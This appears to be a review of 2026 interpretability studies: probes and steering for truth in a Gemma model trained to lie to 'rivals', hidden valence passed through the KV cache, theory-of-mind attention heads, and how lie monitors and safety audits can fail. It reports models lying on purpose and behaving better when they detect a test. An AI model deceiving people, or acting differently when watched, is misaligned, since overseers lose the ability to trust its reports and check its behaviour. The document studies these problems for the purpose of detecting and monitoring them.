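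Li and colleagues suggest that a model may represent how likely a statement is to be true even when it writes something false, but they don't claim to understand what their edit does inside the model. The evidence shows that a fixed vector can make some older models give more answers that a judge considers true, with a modest benefit on other questions. It doesn't establish that the edit works by changing the model's estimate of what is true.

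### A truth direction in a model trained to lie

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to separate the truth from the answer a model is supposed to give. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. Gemma-2-9B learned from rewards to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, and after training it lied to rivals every time. The letters that stood for 0 and 1 changed on every trial, so no letter always meant the same answer.

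Jayabahu trained a probe for the secret bit on conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, its AUC at the final layer was 0.006, where 0.5 is chance, so it ranked them almost exactly backwards. This doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth, because a second probe, trained on conversations of both kinds, scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always identical, so the first probe could have learned to detect either one. If it learned the expected answer, it would rank conversations with rivals backwards, because there the two are opposites.

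The second probe was better than the first, but steering along its direction had less effect. In the model trained to lie, adding a vector in that direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical hidden state. Jayabahu also tested the original Gemma model with a prompt that told it to deceive rivals. When the true bit was 1, steering at layer 32 along the second probe's direction varied the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%. With the first probe's direction, the range was 16% to 93%.

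These edits add the same vector whatever the true bit is. An edit toward "the bit is 1" should help on some trials and hurt on others, and the two effects could cancel in the average. Jayabahu therefore repeated the experiment with the second probe's direction, adding the vector when the true bit was 1 and subtracting it when the bit was 0. In principle, this is a good test of whether moving the feature toward the truth makes the answer truthful. The results were identical to those of the unsigned edit, but they could hardly have differed, because the two edits were the same when the bit was 1, and the model gave no truthful answers under either edit when the bit was 0. Jayabahu therefore doesn't count the signed version as independent support for the finding that this direction has little effect.

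After a strong enough push along either of the two directions at layer 24, the prompted model answered 1 to every rival if the push was positive and 0 if it was negative, regardless of the true bit. Jayabahu points out that a directional effect like this can't distinguish a bias toward one answer from a truth feature that the model uses.

If the model lies to rivals by reading the bit and reversing it, then an edit that made it read the bit as 1 should have made it answer 0. It answered 1, so the edit probably acted on the answer after the reversal. The steering experiments included only rivals, and a better test would apply the same edit in conversations with allies too. The two sets of answers should move in opposite directions if the edit changes the bit before the reversal, and in the same direction if it changes the answer itself.

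Erasing the direction didn't change the model's behaviour, but this result is uninformative because a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly. Removing up to eight dimensions also left the bit partly decodable. The study does support the claim that a lying model's hidden state can still contain the true bit. But the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. When the model had to work the bit out from a comparison, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation could recover it only in later layers, and no model in the study learned through rewards to lie about such a bit.

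### A hidden difference behind identical text

Steering a model while it writes also changes the text it reads later, so a later choice may depend only on that text. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment that rules this out. They built a vector for valence, which is how good or bad a state is, from two sets of passages, one about states such as contentment and relief and the other about states such as distress and dread.

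Without steering, the model first wrote six short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Berg and Kaiser then ran the finished text through the model again, adding the vector only at tokens from one zone's passages. They switched steering off, asked the model which zone it would continue in, and compared its margin between the two names with the margin from an unedited run. The text was the same in both runs, so the edit could affect the choice only through the KV cache, the record of earlier tokens that attention reads from.

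In OLMo-2-32B, over 160 conversations, a positive vector moved the choice toward the edited zone and a negative one moved it away, by an amount that grew with the strength. Random directions of equal size had much smaller effects. The result was robust in five of seven models, with Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B as the exceptions. The other controls were unusually thorough:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
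| Vectors for indoor/outdoor, large/small and fast/slow | Smaller effects than valence in the five models |
| Reverse the vector's sign | The preference could reverse, even against the tone of the text |
| Ask which zone to avoid | The effect reversed in every model that had shown one |
| Ask the model to repeat a passage | Accuracy stayed about the same in five of the seven models |
| Show only the zone's name, with no passage | The effect exceeded that of all 24 random directions in every model but Gemma |
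| Reduce the strength to as little as 1/32 | The effect remained detectable in the three models tested |

The "avoid" question works like a swap of answer labels, and the effect followed the meaning of the question, not the zone's name. Nobody edited the hidden state at the point of choice, so the added vector couldn't stay in the sum there and push directly on the output. Some later computation had to use the edited states, which the TruthfulQA experiments did not establish.

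It is less certain what information that computation used. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the vector mainly attaches a value to the place, which can inform anyone's choice. They began with the idea that a model with a stake in its own states should choose according to them. But steering passages about visits by someone called Maya moved the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in three models. The edit also changed the model's predictions about a person who had visited neither zone.

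In a separate experiment, OLMo could call a tool that cleared any steering. It called the tool on about 35% of turns under the full negative vector, 7% under random vectors and 4% to 5% under positive ones. However, it could see what it had written under steering, so it may have been reacting to the gloomy text.

The strongest conclusion is that several models carry a planted mark of good or bad forward from earlier text and use it when making choices. The experiment with fixed text doesn't show how much these marks affect choices in ordinary runs, where the words usually carry the same information. Berg and Kaiser say their results don't establish that the models experience anything.

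### How much of an effect passes through attention

Suppose Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Predicting where Alice would look for it requires using her outdated belief. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) investigates how Qwen2.5-14B answers such questions. Patching individual attention heads between matched stories revealed two largely separate groups. Heads in the middle layers respond to whether a character's belief still matches the world, and later heads retrieve the location.

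The middle group doesn't seem to be specific to beliefs. Mostly the same heads mattered when the outdated information was in a photograph or in a Python copy of a list that had since changed. Sahin and colleagues also steered 22 of these heads on belief questions. Compared with random vectors of equal size, vectors from belief stories moved the margin by 20.9, vectors from photograph stories by 23.2 and vectors from code by 15.6. Reversing the vectors reversed the effect, and assigning them to the wrong heads reduced it to less than 1.

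Another experiment measured how the signal reaches the answer. An attention head produces a query, a vector that determines which earlier tokens the head draws information from. Just before the layers that contain 26 retrieval heads, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state on true-belief stories from the average on false-belief stories. Subtracting four times this difference from a false-belief story's hidden state made the heads attend more to the truck's current location, and adding it to a true-belief story's hidden state made them attend more to the truck's old location.

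They then kept the edit but restored the retrieval heads' queries to their unedited values. If the edit works by redirecting attention, this should undo its effect on the answer. They also tried the reverse, copying only the steered queries into an unedited run.

| Change in the margin | False belief, difference subtracted | True belief, difference added |
|---|---|---|
| Full effect of steering | 13.49 | 5.37 |
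| Undone by restoring the retrieval heads' queries | 2.80 (20.8%) | 3.11 (58.0%) |
| Undone by restoring other heads' queries | 0.71 (5.2%) | 0.36 (6.7%) |
| Produced by the steered queries alone | 4.07 (30.1%) | 1.75 (32.6%) |

Few steering studies measure what share of an effect passes through the proposed mechanism. Here that share is clearly above the control, but in false-belief stories restoring the queries left almost four fifths of the effect in place. The edit may have produced this remainder through other components or by acting more directly on the output. The two kinds of query edit needn't add up to the whole effect, so the percentages are evidence that the route through the queries matters, not an exact division.

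The effect on the answers was less impressive. In false-belief stories, steering moved the margin by 13.49 on average but lowered accuracy only from 96.9% to 94.2%. A random vector lowered it to 94.7%, and a vector built from shuffled labels lowered it to 92.0%. In true-belief stories, the real vector lowered accuracy more than either control did, from 92.9% to 64.4%, while the random vector lowered it to 85.8% and the shuffled-label vector to 78.2%. But the researchers chose the steering strength by testing a range of values on the same stories, which may overstate the effect.

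Adding the vector also lowered the probability of the right answer to simple location questions from 0.900 to 0.634, even though no one in those prompts had a belief about the location. This is possibly because the outdated location always came first in the stories, so the vector might partly represent "use the first location". Sahin and colleagues tested the middle-layer heads on code in which the answer's position stayed fixed, and patching those heads still changed the model's answer. Position therefore probably doesn't explain the effect of patching the heads, but this test doesn't show what the later steering vector contains.

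The evidence supports a shared mechanism that helps the model handle outdated information in all three tasks and acts partly through the retrieval heads' queries. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional circuits that deal only with beliefs. Because there are only two possible locations, they also can't clearly distinguish a pointer to the right location from a bias toward one of the two.

### Audits that suppress signs of a test

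A model that detects a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. An auditor could try to find the direction that represents this detection, steer against it, and run the test again. Suppose the model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test scenarios without the edit and in 60 with it (these numbers are invented). The obvious interpretation is that the model had been behaving well because it detected the test.

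Other explanations need to be ruled out first. If random vectors that disturb the model by the same amount raise the count only to 15, general disturbance is a poor explanation. But test scenarios tend to be tense and somewhat artificial, so a vector built from them may also represent suspicion or caution. Suppressing caution would increase misbehaviour even if the model had not recognised the test. Vectors for caution and for artificial-sounding text would therefore be better controls than random ones.

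Even if the edit passes these controls, 6% is not an estimate of how often the unedited model would misbehave in real use. There, the input may contain no sign of a test, and the model's other hidden features will differ from those in an edited test. The auditor would learn more by also checking whether the unedited model misbehaves more often in scenarios it doesn't seem to recognise as tests. If it does, that would support the result from the edit.

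If suppression changes nothing, that doesn't prove the model is safe either, because it may still represent the test elsewhere in the hidden state. Jayabahu, for example, could still recover the secret bit after erasing the direction for it. A rise in misbehaviour is still a useful warning, because it gives the auditor specific scenarios to investigate without any edit.

### What this means for monitors

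Developers want to detect deception by reading a model's hidden states while it runs. Suppose a developer trains a probe for this purpose, steers the model along the probe's direction, and finds that the model lies less. The probe may still not measure the variable that causes the lying. A developer who assumes it does could deploy a monitor that misses lies, and might relax other checks because of it.

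Jayabahu's experiments show how this could happen. The direction that had more effect on the answers came from the probe that ranked conversations with rivals backwards, so a developer who chose between the two probes by steering would have picked the wrong monitor. Ordinary validation wouldn't have caught the mistake. In a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfect on new conversations with allies, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

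Causal evidence matters for a lie monitor because a probe that reads something merely correlated with lying may fail when the model or its prompts change. A monitor should be more reliable if it reads a variable the model needs in order to lie. Steering alone doesn't show that the model needs a variable, because the model might lie through a different mechanism in ordinary runs. Some edits even produce the answer through a mechanism the unedited model never uses, so a monitor on the edited direction would have nothing to detect.

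The most direct way to test a monitor is on unedited runs, some where the model lies and some where it doesn't, including cases where the truth differs from the expected answer. Jayabahu recommends training probes on both kinds of run, but acknowledges that a developer may have no labelled lies from a model that nobody has caught lying.

"Interpretability team priorities update" (Jack Lindsey, December 2026) reports that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs in production. The company's interpretability team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That level of trust seems reasonable, since a monitor can catch problems that other checks miss even if no one yet knows whether it reads the variable the model acts on.
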